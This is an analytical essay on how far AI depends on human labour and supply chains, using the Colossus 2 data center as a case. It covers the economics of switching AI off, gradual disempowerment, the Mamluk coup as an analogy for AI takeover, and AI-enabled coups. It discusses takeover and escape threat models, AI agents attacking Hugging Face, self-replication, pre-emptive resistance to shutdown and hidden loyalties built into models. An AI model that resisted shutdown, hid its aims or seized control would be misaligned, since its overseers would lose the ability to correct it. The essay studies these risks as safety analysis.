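Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that the data center's computers can draw 946 megawatts and that it has cost $35.8 billion so far. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. By November 2026, only one site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) was larger. About one in five of Epoch AI's power estimates is probably wrong by more than a factor of 1.4.

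None of the electricity comes from a public utility. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile based partly on satellite images, counts about 59 gas turbines at an old power station just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, in May 2026. Together they could generate about 1,300 megawatts. Many are on trailers, and xAI rents turbines from a company called Solaris.

The site also needs power for cooling, because chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. Chillers and long banks of fans carry the heat away. Epoch AI usually assumes that a site like this draws 1.4 times as much power at its peak as its computers alone. For Colossus 2 that is about 1,320 megawatts, roughly the most those 59 turbines could produce.

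Colossus 2 contains about 550,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia designs them, but TSMC makes them in Taiwan, using chip-printing machines, the most advanced of which come only from the Dutch company ASML. The processors also need very fast memory, nearly all of which comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. If deliveries stopped, the site would keep running at first but gradually lose capacity as fans, memory and turbine blades wore out and its technicians ran out of spares.

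The wait for some new large gas turbines is more than five years, according to an Oak Ridge report cited in The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026). SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, has started making turbine blades itself, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (2026). That makes the company less dependent on suppliers, but the AI still depends on people.

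*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate between Ajeya Cotra, the METR researcher who estimated how much AI speeds up AI research, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about robots and self-driving cars for years. Cotra says AI companies are already straining TSMC's capacity, and that TSMC isn't expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects within a year or two.

AI could already do some of the desk work in this supply chain, such as writing the software that schedules computing jobs, ordering parts and looking for faults in sensor readings. Lee suspects that machines do most of the routine work in chip factories, and that people are there largely because the machines sometimes break. Repairs are much harder to automate, since someone has to go and find out why, for example, a turbine in Southaven has stopped.

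### How long AI will need people

*Self-sufficiency* is the ability of AI systems to keep running and replace their own hardware without human labour. In January 2026, Cotra proposed testing for it by asking whether AIs could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every person suddenly died. They would need robots to maintain the power supply, mine pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power stations. They clearly couldn't do this today. She guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AIs.

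Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient within ten years, and could be within five. Lee thinks there is less than a 10% chance of this within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 or 20% chance it will never happen.

Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about robots. Manufacturers already produce thousands of humanoid robots, perhaps tens of thousands, but the robots aren't very useful. Cotra thinks the main problem is their brains, which AI companies are improving quickly. Lee thinks their bodies are also far from good enough. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it, and a human body can work for decades. Lee once reported on a small delivery robot that worked well and seemed about to appear everywhere. Six years later, the company behind it had grown a lot, but the robots were still not everywhere.

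The number of robots at work depends heavily on how long each one lasts. Suppose, as an invented example, that factories make 10,000 humanoid robots this year and double their output every year. In the eleventh year they would make about 10 million. If each robot lasted ten years, about 20 million would then be at work, roughly the number of people Cotra thinks AI needs now. If each lasted a week, only about 200,000 would be at work at any one time.

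Lee also doubts that AIs would know enough. He thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. Much of what the workers know, such as which setting stops a particular machine from failing, isn't written down. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this kind of work because chips are so profitable, and that a clever enough AI could learn the rest by trial and error. She also thinks superintelligent AI might skip humanoid robots and invent tiny machines that reproduce like bacteria.

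Cotra's reply is convincing for jobs inside a chip factory, where there is a lot of money to be made, but less so for the thousands of trades further up the supply chain. Lee's examples include miners in Chile and people who climb telephone poles to replace cables. A robot may do 99% of such a job, but a person still has to be there to do the rest.

AI could become dangerous well before it is self-sufficient. Lee agrees that an AI could in theory run a society through people who wear cameras and earpieces and follow its instructions, a decade or more before robots could replace them. He thinks this would still take tens of millions of people, and he hopes they would refuse. Cotra wants researchers to track how many people AI needs, because an AI that needs only a thousand could rely on threats or bribes, while one that needs millions would need the cooperation of a society.

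Software can also spread without new hardware. The UK AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that models were getting better, in simplified tests, at skills they would need to copy themselves across the internet, but were unlikely to succeed under real conditions. An AI that did succeed would still run on computers that people own and repair.

### When dependence gives the supplier power

Being needed gives a supplier power only if it can decide to withhold what it supplies. Farmers depend on bees to pollinate many of their crops, and on cattle for milk and meat. They therefore have a reason to feed and shelter these animals, but the animals have no say in how people treat them. A hive can't refuse to pollinate an orchard until the farmer stops spraying it.

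An AI could need people to survive and still control them. Our cells have this relationship, in an extreme form, with mitochondria, which supply them with energy. Mitochondria descend from bacteria that once lived independently. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, notes that most of their genes have since moved into the nucleus of the host cell, which put the host in control of the mitochondria. We can't live without them, but they no longer control even their own reproduction.

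The people who supply Colossus 2, unlike bees, can choose to stop. The turbine company could take back its turbines, and technicians could walk out. But they have to notice a threat, agree to act and be able to bear the consequences. OpenAI took eight days to notice that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Agreement is difficult because another supplier may be happy to take the contract, and because people differ on which warnings are serious. It helps that a few people control some of the most important parts of the supply chain. TSMC's managers, for example, could do far more to slow AI down than a million AI users could.

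In a 2015 remark that AI Impacts quotes, Bostrom responds to the suggestion that we could just switch an AI off. He argues that an intelligent opponent would stop us, and that this is why chimpanzees never switched off humanity. He mimes choking to show that people have an off switch too, and expects a superintelligent AI to be much better than we are at protecting its own.

The comparison with early humans makes AI look more secure than it currently is, because early humans were scattered across a continent and did not share a power supply. By contrast, hundreds of the agents that attacked Hugging Face stopped at once. To be as hard to switch off as humanity was, an AI would have to hide its intentions, get copies of itself into many places, or become too useful to lose. The last requires no plan by the AI, because people can make it that useful just by giving it more work.

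### The cost of switching off

Suppose a country produces 100 units of goods a year and learns that its AI may cause a disaster that would cost 200 units (both numbers are invented). If the country switches the AI off, it loses the AI's share of its output until people can take over the work. The more the country relies on AI, the longer this takes, because fewer people still know how to do the jobs.

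| Share of output from AI | Years to replace it | Cost of switching off | Chance of disaster that would justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 5 | more than 2.5% |
| 20% | 2 | 40 | more than 20% |
| 50% | 4 | 200 | none, since the cost equals the damage |

The last column is the loss from switching off divided by the 200 units of damage. In the first row, a fairly weak warning justifies action. In the last row, the country would do no better by switching off even if it were certain of the disaster. In reality, the possible damage would probably grow with reliance too, and a threat to everyone's lives would justify accepting almost any loss. But early warnings are rarely that clear, and people easily talk themselves out of acting on a vague warning when acting means a large loss.

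Something similar has already happened at Colossus 2, although the complaint was about air pollution, not AI. In April 2026, the civil rights organisation NAACP sued xAI for running the Southaven turbines without permits that the NAACP says the law requires. In May, it asked the court for an emergency order to shut them down. xAI answered that its data centres "cannot currently function" without the turbines.

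In June the US Justice Department took xAI's side, arguing that the lawsuit "threatens American national, economic, and energy security", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOJ Says xAI Gas Turbines Needed for National Security* (2026). Engadget's *Justice Department backs xAI in NAACP lawsuit over data center pollution* reports that xAI's chatbot Grok is one of only four AI models that the US military uses for critical work on its top-secret networks. The military's chief AI officer told the court that the military relies on versions of Grok for intelligence and choosing targets.

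In October, Judge Debra Brown refused the government's request to dismiss the lawsuit, and then xAI's. She wrote that she did not consider the government's security concerns relevant, according to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*. Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026) quotes her explanation that Congress meant to let individuals sue even when governments decline to enforce the law. But when she ruled on xAI's request on 30 October, more than five months after the NAACP asked for the emergency order, she had still not decided whether the turbines must stop. The government asked to appeal at the end of November (Setty, 2026, *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*).

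SpaceXAI's staff could turn off the computers themselves much faster than this, but settling a disagreement about whether anyone should takes months. The government opposed the shutdown because its armed forces had come to rely on the AI. A court might move faster if the danger were to the whole population instead of to the lungs of people living nearby. The company's opponents did at least get a hearing, against the wishes of both the company and the government.

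### Trading with a partner that can do without you

People might not need to threaten AI if both sides gain from working together. Mohseni discusses several versions of this hope. In one, the economics writer Noah Smith argues that most people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at everything, because the computing power to run AI is limited. Suppose an hour of computing earns a drug company $1,000 but would save a shop only $30 on its accounts. The drug company will outbid the shop for computing, so the shop will keep paying a bookkeeper.

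This works only while computing is scarce. If producing another hour of computing costs $2, the bookkeeper can't charge more than $2 for the same work. Smith himself allows that if people can turn energy into more computing, it might be more profitable to use the energy for AI and let humans starve. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is optimistic for a different reason, which is that people care about other people. Some customers will no doubt always prefer a human nurse or singer, but they will need an income to pay for one.

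Mohseni uses a simple model to work out when such a partnership can last. People and AI divide a fixed stock of resources. People get a share x, and they need at least x_h to be as well off as they were before AI. The AI gets the rest. Without people it would be less productive, and θ (theta) is the fraction of its productivity that it would keep. If the AI doesn't care about people, it gains from working with them only if 1 − x is greater than θ. Both sides therefore gain only if

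x_h < x < 1 − θ

Suppose AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands, so that people need only a quarter of them to live as well as before. If the AI would be 60% as productive without people, it would give them up to 40% of the resources to keep their help. That is more than the quarter they need, so a deal is possible. If it would be 80% as productive, it would give them at most 20%, leaving them worse off than before AI existed. Their share must also be large enough to sustain human workers and institutions, which I assume takes less than a quarter. The AI's capability affects this calculation only through how much it still needs people.

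People might accept the 20% anyway, because refusing could leave them even worse off. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed. If the AI is already competing with people for land and energy, failed talks wouldn't return them to the world before AI.

Once an uncaring AI needs nothing from people, they can get a good deal from it only if they are able to damage it. In the same example, they would have to be able to destroy more than a quarter of its output. Being able to destroy 30 units is enough of a threat when the AI produces 100, but not when it produces 1,000, because 30 units is then only 3% of its output. An AI that expects to grow stronger also can't credibly promise to keep today's terms, which gives people a reason to act early and the AI a reason to worry that they will.

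Mohseni assumes that AI will need people less as it becomes more capable, but the dependence could last if new tasks for people keep appearing. Barnett argues that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. That may be true if the AI wants nothing people have, but humans did not need gorillas and still cleared the forests they lived in.

The partnership can survive without dependence if the AI cares enough about people. In Mohseni's model, an AI that always wants more resources would have to care about people almost perfectly as it became more capable. If less caring AIs keep more resources and so spread faster, the caring ones last only while someone reliably penalises the others, as breeders did with aggressive dogs. Developers still have to get an AI's aims right, and dependence gives them time to do so.

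### Institutions that need people

People also depend on companies and governments, which have mostly had to treat people tolerably because they needed people in return. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could remove this need. People could then lose control of their future even if no AI tried to take it and each AI did what its user asked.

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and for more than a century about 60% of output has gone to pay workers. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have money because companies need their work. If AI does the work instead, most of that money will stop going to workers, and companies will have less reason to make what workers want. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose business to one that lets AI make decisions faster.

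*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that workers will first face competition from other people who work with AI. If these people are more efficient but their work reflects human values less well, those values could fade from important work before anyone hands a job over to AI completely.

Governments have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues think this is a major reason states came to educate their citizens and give them political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives.

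Oil-rich states show what can happen when a government needs its people less. Political scientists use the term *rentier state* for a country that lives on income such as oil revenue rather than mainly on taxes. Citizens who pay no tax tend to take less part in politics, and the government can use the oil money to keep the elite and the army loyal. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies could become similarly independent of its people. It might go further than any oil state, since AI could also replace soldiers and police. Replacing them would make it easier for a few people to seize power.

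Oil doesn't determine a country's politics, however. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions can survive large oil revenues. But Norway's government still needs its citizens, who work and pay high taxes. No government has yet stopped needing its citizens in this way, so we don't know whether strong institutions would survive that too.

Culture has depended on people to spread ideas, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with them. If AIs write, recommend and pass on most ideas, a harmful one could outlast the people it harms. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed an unstable and sometimes hostile persona called Sydney. People wrote so much about Sydney that it became part of the training data for later models, and Meta's Llama 3.1 could imitate it after a few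 lines of prompting.

In *relative disempowerment*, the milder outcome Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay rich but have less and less say in what the economy and the state do. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and materials. Both count as displacement because people lose control over their future, as gorillas do even in a well-funded reserve.

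If the state taxed AI and paid everyone an income to replace lost wages, people would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to correct another often moves the problem in this way, and that companies will also use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion.

### Objections to gradual disempowerment

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, replies that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. This is an important protection, and the Southaven lawsuit shows that legal rights can matter even when a government and a powerful company oppose them. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that voting could continue and matter less if politicians rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass and how to write them.

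The British monarchy shows that formal power can outlast real power. Parliament still passes laws in the king's name, though he doesn't decide what they say. But English kings lost their power partly through open conflict, not just by relying on clever advisers. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed after they defied Parliament. This history supports the claim that a title isn't enough to keep a ruler in control, but not the claim that rulers gradually lose power without noticing.

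People might also keep their influence by owning things. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Mohseni cites, thinks that humans could live on retirement income from their property as long as all parties accept a common law. They could have AIs invest for them, so they wouldn't need to outsmart the market themselves. This seems a good answer for people who own a lot, provided that the state keeps protecting their property, but many people own very little. Someone who lives entirely on investments also can't fall back on wages, as a worker who loses her savings can, if the state stops enforcing the rules.

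*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios and points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A war over Taiwan or a long shortage of turbines could interrupt it. That would give people more time, but the pressure to replace them would return unless the interruption were permanent.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad. People are often selfish and incompetent, and an AI that shared their aims might give them more control, much as a good lawyer gives a client more control over a dispute. This is a strong objection to the idea that every handover is a loss, but it depends on the AI being aligned with people in general, not just with the institution that runs it. An AI that faithfully served a tax office might collect more tax without improving anyone's life.

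The same essay argues that people could deal with a gradual problem as it emerges, whereas a takeover by AI or a coup might be over before they could respond. That is a good reason to work on sudden dangers first. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measurements that could help people notice a gradual problem, such as AI's share of the economy and the share of major company decisions that AI makes. But people would have to act on the figures before switching AI off became too harmful. A country that waited until AI did half its work would be in the last row of the table, where switching off does as much harm as the disaster.

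## The Mamluks of Egypt: a force raised and supplied by the rulers it replaced

In the 13th century, the sultans of Egypt relied on slave soldiers whom they had bought as boys, brought up as Muslims and trained to fight on horseback. Many came from Turkic peoples of the steppe north of the Black Sea. Such a soldier was called a *mamluk*, an Arabic word for an owned person. In 1250 a group of mamluks killed the sultan Turanshah, and they and their successors ruled Egypt until the Ottoman Empire conquered it in 1517.

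The sultans chose, taught and fed the men who replaced them, whereas gorillas did none of this for the first humans. At least two works compare AI to the mamluks. The essay *al-Mamluk Takeover* treats their coup as a medieval failure of alignment, and *Precedents for the Unprecedented* includes it in a long list of historical parallels for dangerous AI. The essay claims that the mamluks showed "perfect initial obedience" before the coup, but historians give a more complicated account.

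### Why sultans bought their soldiers

Saladin's family, the Ayyubids, divided Egypt and Syria among themselves and often fought each other over them. A sultan's brothers and uncles were dangerous rivals, and his officers could defect with their men to whichever relative offered more. A boy from the steppe had no relatives in Egypt to fight for, and he owed his training, pay and eventual freedom to the man who bought him. If he did well, he could become an amir, or commander, and receive an *iqta*, the right to collect the revenue from a piece of land.

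According to *al-Mamluk Takeover*, two rules kept mamluks from building lasting power. A mamluk's land went back to the state when he died, and his sons could not become mamluks because they were born free Muslims. The land rule may not have been strict, since a later chronicler reports that sons could inherit the land.

Al-Salih Ayyub, who ruled Egypt from 1240 to 1249, probably bought more Turkic mamluks than any Ayyubid before him. Lev (2023), in *The Enigma of the Baḥrīyah*, shows that he had good reason to doubt them. Shortly before he came to power, an uncle took Damascus from him, and most of his mamluks deserted. The few who stayed fended off a Bedouin threat, but he spent seven months in prison. He then gained the throne of Egypt because mamluks of a deceased Ayyubid helped overthrow his brother and invited him in. He didn't trust them either. He arrested their commander, took their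 land and gave it to his own mamluks.

Lev finds no clear answer to why al-Salih kept buying such soldiers, and sees little truth in later chroniclers' claim that his Kurdish troops' treachery was to blame. Perhaps al-Salih thought the alternatives were worse. Whatever his reason, he gave power to a kind of soldier that had already failed him. An AI company under pressure from a rival might likewise give power to a model with a known fault.

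### The killing of Turanshah

King Louis IX of France invaded Egypt in 1249, and al-Salih died that November, during the war. His widow, Shajar al-Durr, herself a former slave, hid his death until she had secured the army's support for his son Turanshah. According to *Shajar al-Durr*, a study of her reign, she told only the eunuch in charge of al-Salih's mamluks. The mamluks' support already mattered, even though Turanshah was still far away in what is now southeastern Turkey.

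Turanshah reached the army in February 1250. In April, with mamluks playing a leading part, it destroyed Louis's forces and captured him. *Louis IX and the transition from Ayyubid to Mamluk sultanate* (El-Merheb, 2024) describes how the new sultan then turned nearly everyone with power against him. He gave the main offices to followers he had brought with him and dismissed some of his father's most experienced officers. He had promised Alexandria to Aqtay, who led al-Salih's Bahriyya regiment of mamluks, but did not hand it over. When drunk, Turanshah reportedly sliced the tops off candles with his sword and shouted that he would do the same to the Bahriyya. He was also about to release Louis in return for a ransom and the city of Damietta, which would have let him carry out the purge his officers feared.

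On 2 May, after a banquet, a mamluk named Baybars struck Turanshah with a sword but only wounded him, then ran away. Turanshah publicly accused the Bahriyya, who feared he would have them killed if he survived. They surrounded the wooden tower where he had taken refuge and threatened to burn it down. He came out, offered Aqtay anything he wanted, then ran for the Nile. Baybars caught and killed him.

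The Bahriyya could not have done this if the rest of the army had fought back. Lev thinks it was a small regiment and rejects later claims that it made up most of the army. But sergeants of another elite force told their men that the attack was for the best. Husam al-Din, a veteran commander whom Turanshah had just dismissed, had cavalry nearby. In one chronicle he shows no enthusiasm for a rescue, and in another he sets out but turns back when the mamluks tell him that the sultan is dead, although Turanshah was apparently still alive in the tower. One source mentions 23 conspirators, including people from al-Salih's household, and El-Merheb suspects a joint plot.

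The main chronicler, Ibn Wasil, was a friend of Husam al-Din, and Lev argues that he shaped his account to make Turanshah look unfit to rule. On his way through Damascus, Turanshah had behaved sensibly, rewarding the local amirs and keeping the governor in his post. The winners may have shaped the story about the candles partly to excuse what they did. The fear of a purge has better support, because Aqtay also told the captured French that this was his reason.

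*al-Mamluk Takeover* compares this fear to an AI's expectation that people will shut it down. The comparison is fair, because the mamluks only had to believe that the sultan would destroy them unless they acted first, while they had the weapons to do so. They did not need a long-standing ambition to rule.

### Loyalty to a dead master

The mamluks were loyal to al-Salih and to one another more than to his family. LibreTexts' *The Mamluk Sultanate*, a university textbook, describes Turanshah's killers as loyal to his father, al-Salih. They put Shajar al-Durr on the throne because she had been their master's wife and had helped him govern. Soon afterwards they defeated an invading Ayyubid army and led one of al-Salih's old enemies past his tomb, calling out to ask their dead master whether he could see his enemy. Such displays also helped the mamluks claim that al-Salih had passed his power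 to them, so devotion was not necessarily the only motive.

Loyalty to a person causes trouble when the person is replaced. If a company trains an AI to obey its chief executive and the board then dismisses her, it is unclear whether the AI would obey her, the board or her successor. Developers who want a loyal AI have to decide in advance what it should be loyal to.

### What happened to the dynasty and the country

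Shajar al-Durr ruled for three months before she had to marry Aybak, a mamluk commander, who became sultan. To preserve the appearance of Ayyubid rule, the new regime made a six-year-old Ayyubid prince the nominal ruler, and later imprisoned him. Shajar al-Durr had Aybak killed in 1257 and was then killed herself. In 1260 the sultan Qutuz defeated the Mongols, then died in a plot led by Baybars, who succeeded him. *al-Mamluk Takeover* counts 47 sultans in 267 years, an average reign of 5.7 years.

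The Ayyubids lost Egypt in 1250 and most of Syria over the next decade, but one branch still governed the Syrian city of Hama in the 1290s, under the mamluk sultans. Many of Egypt's institutions also survived. Al-Salih's law college became a place where people could complain about officials and where new amirs held their ceremonies. A family whom Shajar al-Durr had paid to recite the Quran at al-Salih's tomb still had the post more than a century later. Beaumont (2004), in *Political Violence and Ideology in Mamluk Society*, writes that the period is best known for its architecture and its political violence.

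The mamluks displaced Egypt's rulers but did not wipe out its people. Most Egyptians had little say before the coup and came under new rulers after it. *al-Mamluk Takeover* calls the result a "civilizational upgrade", because the mamluks stopped the Mongols and made Cairo one of the largest and richest cities of its time. But the mamluks needed farmers to feed them and pay taxes, and they prayed in the same mosques as their subjects. An AI that took control might have no such ties to people.

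### How close is the comparison with AI?

The sultans chose which boys to buy, how to train them and whom to promote. AI developers have far more control, because they can test a model and retrain it. Al-Salih could not retrain the Bahriyya, and could only imprison, exile or kill a disloyal officer. The coup is therefore a better guide to an AI that its developers can no longer correct than to one they can still correct.

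The mamluks also learned their masters' values. When they attacked the tower, a few religious scholars asked how they could call themselves Muslims. The mamluks replied that killing Turanshah was for everyone's benefit. Sharing a religion with the sultan did not stop them from killing him, but it probably influenced how they ruled. Their sultans founded law colleges, a hospital and a school for orphans. If AI is similar, learning from human text might do more to improve life under AI than to keep people in charge of it.

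The mamluks' dependence on the sultan protected him only in some circumstances. In 1220, while crusaders were in Egypt, al-Salih's father al-Kamil discovered a plot among his amirs. He needed them, so he bought them off with money and bigger land grants. A year later, after the crusaders had left, he exiled them and gave their land to his mamluks. Turanshah tried to use the same power over appointments and land while in a camp full of armed men who thought he meant to kill them.

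After the coup, mamluks controlled the treasury and the training of new recruits. Their own sons didn't qualify as mamluks, so they still depended on traders to bring enslaved boys from abroad. Some traders grew rich from this without gaining control of Egypt. The people who supply AI could likewise be needed, and even grow rich, without being in charge.

The comparison with AI has serious limits. The mamluks were human and no more intelligent than the Ayyubids. They won because they were armed, well organised and close to the sultan. The case suggests that a created force doesn't need superior intelligence to displace its creators, but we can't learn from it what superior intelligence would add. The mamluks also had families, a language and memories from before they arrived, so nobody had shaped them from the beginning. They had been enslaved too, and so had grounds for resentment that an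 AI may not share.

### Troops that stayed loyal

*Precedents for the Unprecedented* describes ten hired forces or contractors that turned on their employers or gained the upper hand. They range from Rome's Praetorian Guard, which murdered an emperor and auctioned the throne, to the Wagner Group, a private army that mutinied in Russia in 2023. The paper does not count the forces that stayed loyal, so readers can't tell whether these ten were among 20 such forces, which would be alarming, or among 2,000, which would be much less so.

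Examples of loyal troops are easy to find. Earlier Ayyubid sultans kept mamluks for decades without losing the dynasty's throne to them. When an army sacked Rome in 1527, most of the pope's Swiss Guard died while he escaped.

The Janissaries of the Ottoman Empire don't fit neatly into either list, because their early loyalty didn't last but the sultans eventually regained control. They too were boys whom the state took from their families, converted to Islam and trained as the sultan's slaves. For generations they were disciplined infantry. As they gained wealth and connections in Istanbul, they began to mutiny, block reforms and kill sultans who opposed them. In 1826 Sultan Mahmud II destroyed the corps, and his dynasty outlived it by almost a century.

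### Soldiers who never refuse

Turanshah died because other soldiers would not defend him. If his army had obeyed every order, he would have survived and could have carried out the purge. Better training would have prevented the mamluks' coup by giving one man more power over everyone else.

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn that AI could have this effect. They consider systems that surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. At present, even a dictator needs soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse an order or warn others. If AI does their work and obeys only one person, that check disappears. Davidson and colleagues think that heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies are the most likely to attempt such a coup, and that it could happen even in an established democracy. Gradual disempowerment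 could also make a state need its people less, but it doesn't require anyone to plan to seize power.

Secrecy shows how much the human check is worth. Suppose each person in a plot has a 5% chance of giving it away, independently of the others. With 23 people, as in the Egyptian chronicle, the chance that nobody does is

0.95²³ ≈ 31%

With 200 people, the chance that nobody refuses is less than 0.01%. If AI could replace all but three of them, the chance would be 86%. Two hundred copies of one AI model would not provide 200 separate chances of a refusal, because they share their training and would probably all make the same choice. People also influence one another, as the soldiers who stood by in 1250 did, so large human plots succeed more often than this calculation suggests.

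Davidson and colleagues identify three things that would make a coup easier, two of which concern an AI's loyalty. The first is AI that is openly loyal to the head of an institution, such as a military system that puts the president's orders above the law. The second is a secret loyalty, which someone at an AI company might build into a model that the army later buys. The army could use the model for years without seeing any sign of that loyalty. The experiments in which one model passed a liking for owls to another through lists of numbers suggest that inspectors could read all of the army model's training data and find nothing wrong.

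The remaining danger is that a few people have AI far more capable than anyone else's. Companies already use models that outsiders cannot, such as the internal research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. If AI also takes over building AI, a company will have fewer employees who might notice a plot and object.

### Safeguards and objections

Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to make and enforce rules against misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties, and give several parties access to the most capable ones. They want governments to adopt principles for their own use of advanced AI, supervise the leading companies more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

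A model that refuses to help with a coup would partly replace soldiers who refuse. It might even do better than the troops of 1250, most of whom watched without intervening. But someone who controls the training could remove the refusal, just as training on insecure code made GPT-4o hostile, so no one person should be able to change the training of an important system without others knowing. Relying on the model's refusal also conflicts with a common safety aim, building AI that never resists retraining. Such an AI is less likely to seize power for itself, but it offers no protection against an owner who retrains it to help him seize power.

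Using several suppliers makes it harder for a plotter to control everything. If each supplier has a 5% chance of selling a system with a secret loyalty, an army that buys from only one has a 5% chance of being entirely compromised. With three independent suppliers, the chance that all three systems are compromised falls to about 0.01%, but the chance that at least one is rises to 14%. Using three is therefore better only if the uncompromised systems would resist a compromised one. The Bahriyya were a small part of the army, and they succeeded because the rest of it did not resist them.

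Sharing access is also risky, since each additional user could misuse the system or let someone steal it. Giving access to courts, legislators and independent inspectors seems a reasonable compromise, because they could investigate a suspected plot without everyone having the same tools.

How soon any of this matters depends partly on how quickly robots improve. If Lee is right that they will remain clumsy for decades, a plotter would still need many human soldiers to hold a capital city. But drones don't need hands, and AI could help a plotter watch opponents or spread propaganda well before it could replace an infantry unit.

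In an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter observes that a successful coup would be evidence that alignment works, because the AI would have taken over a country and handed it to the person who gave the order. But the commenter also thinks that attempting one would make it very easy for a misaligned AI to take power for itself, since the plotter would have to trust the AI with the decisive steps and could hardly ask other people to supervise it. I find this convincing, and it gives even a selfish leader a reason not to try if he doubts his AI's loyalty. But al-Salih still built his army around mamluks after most of his had deserted him.
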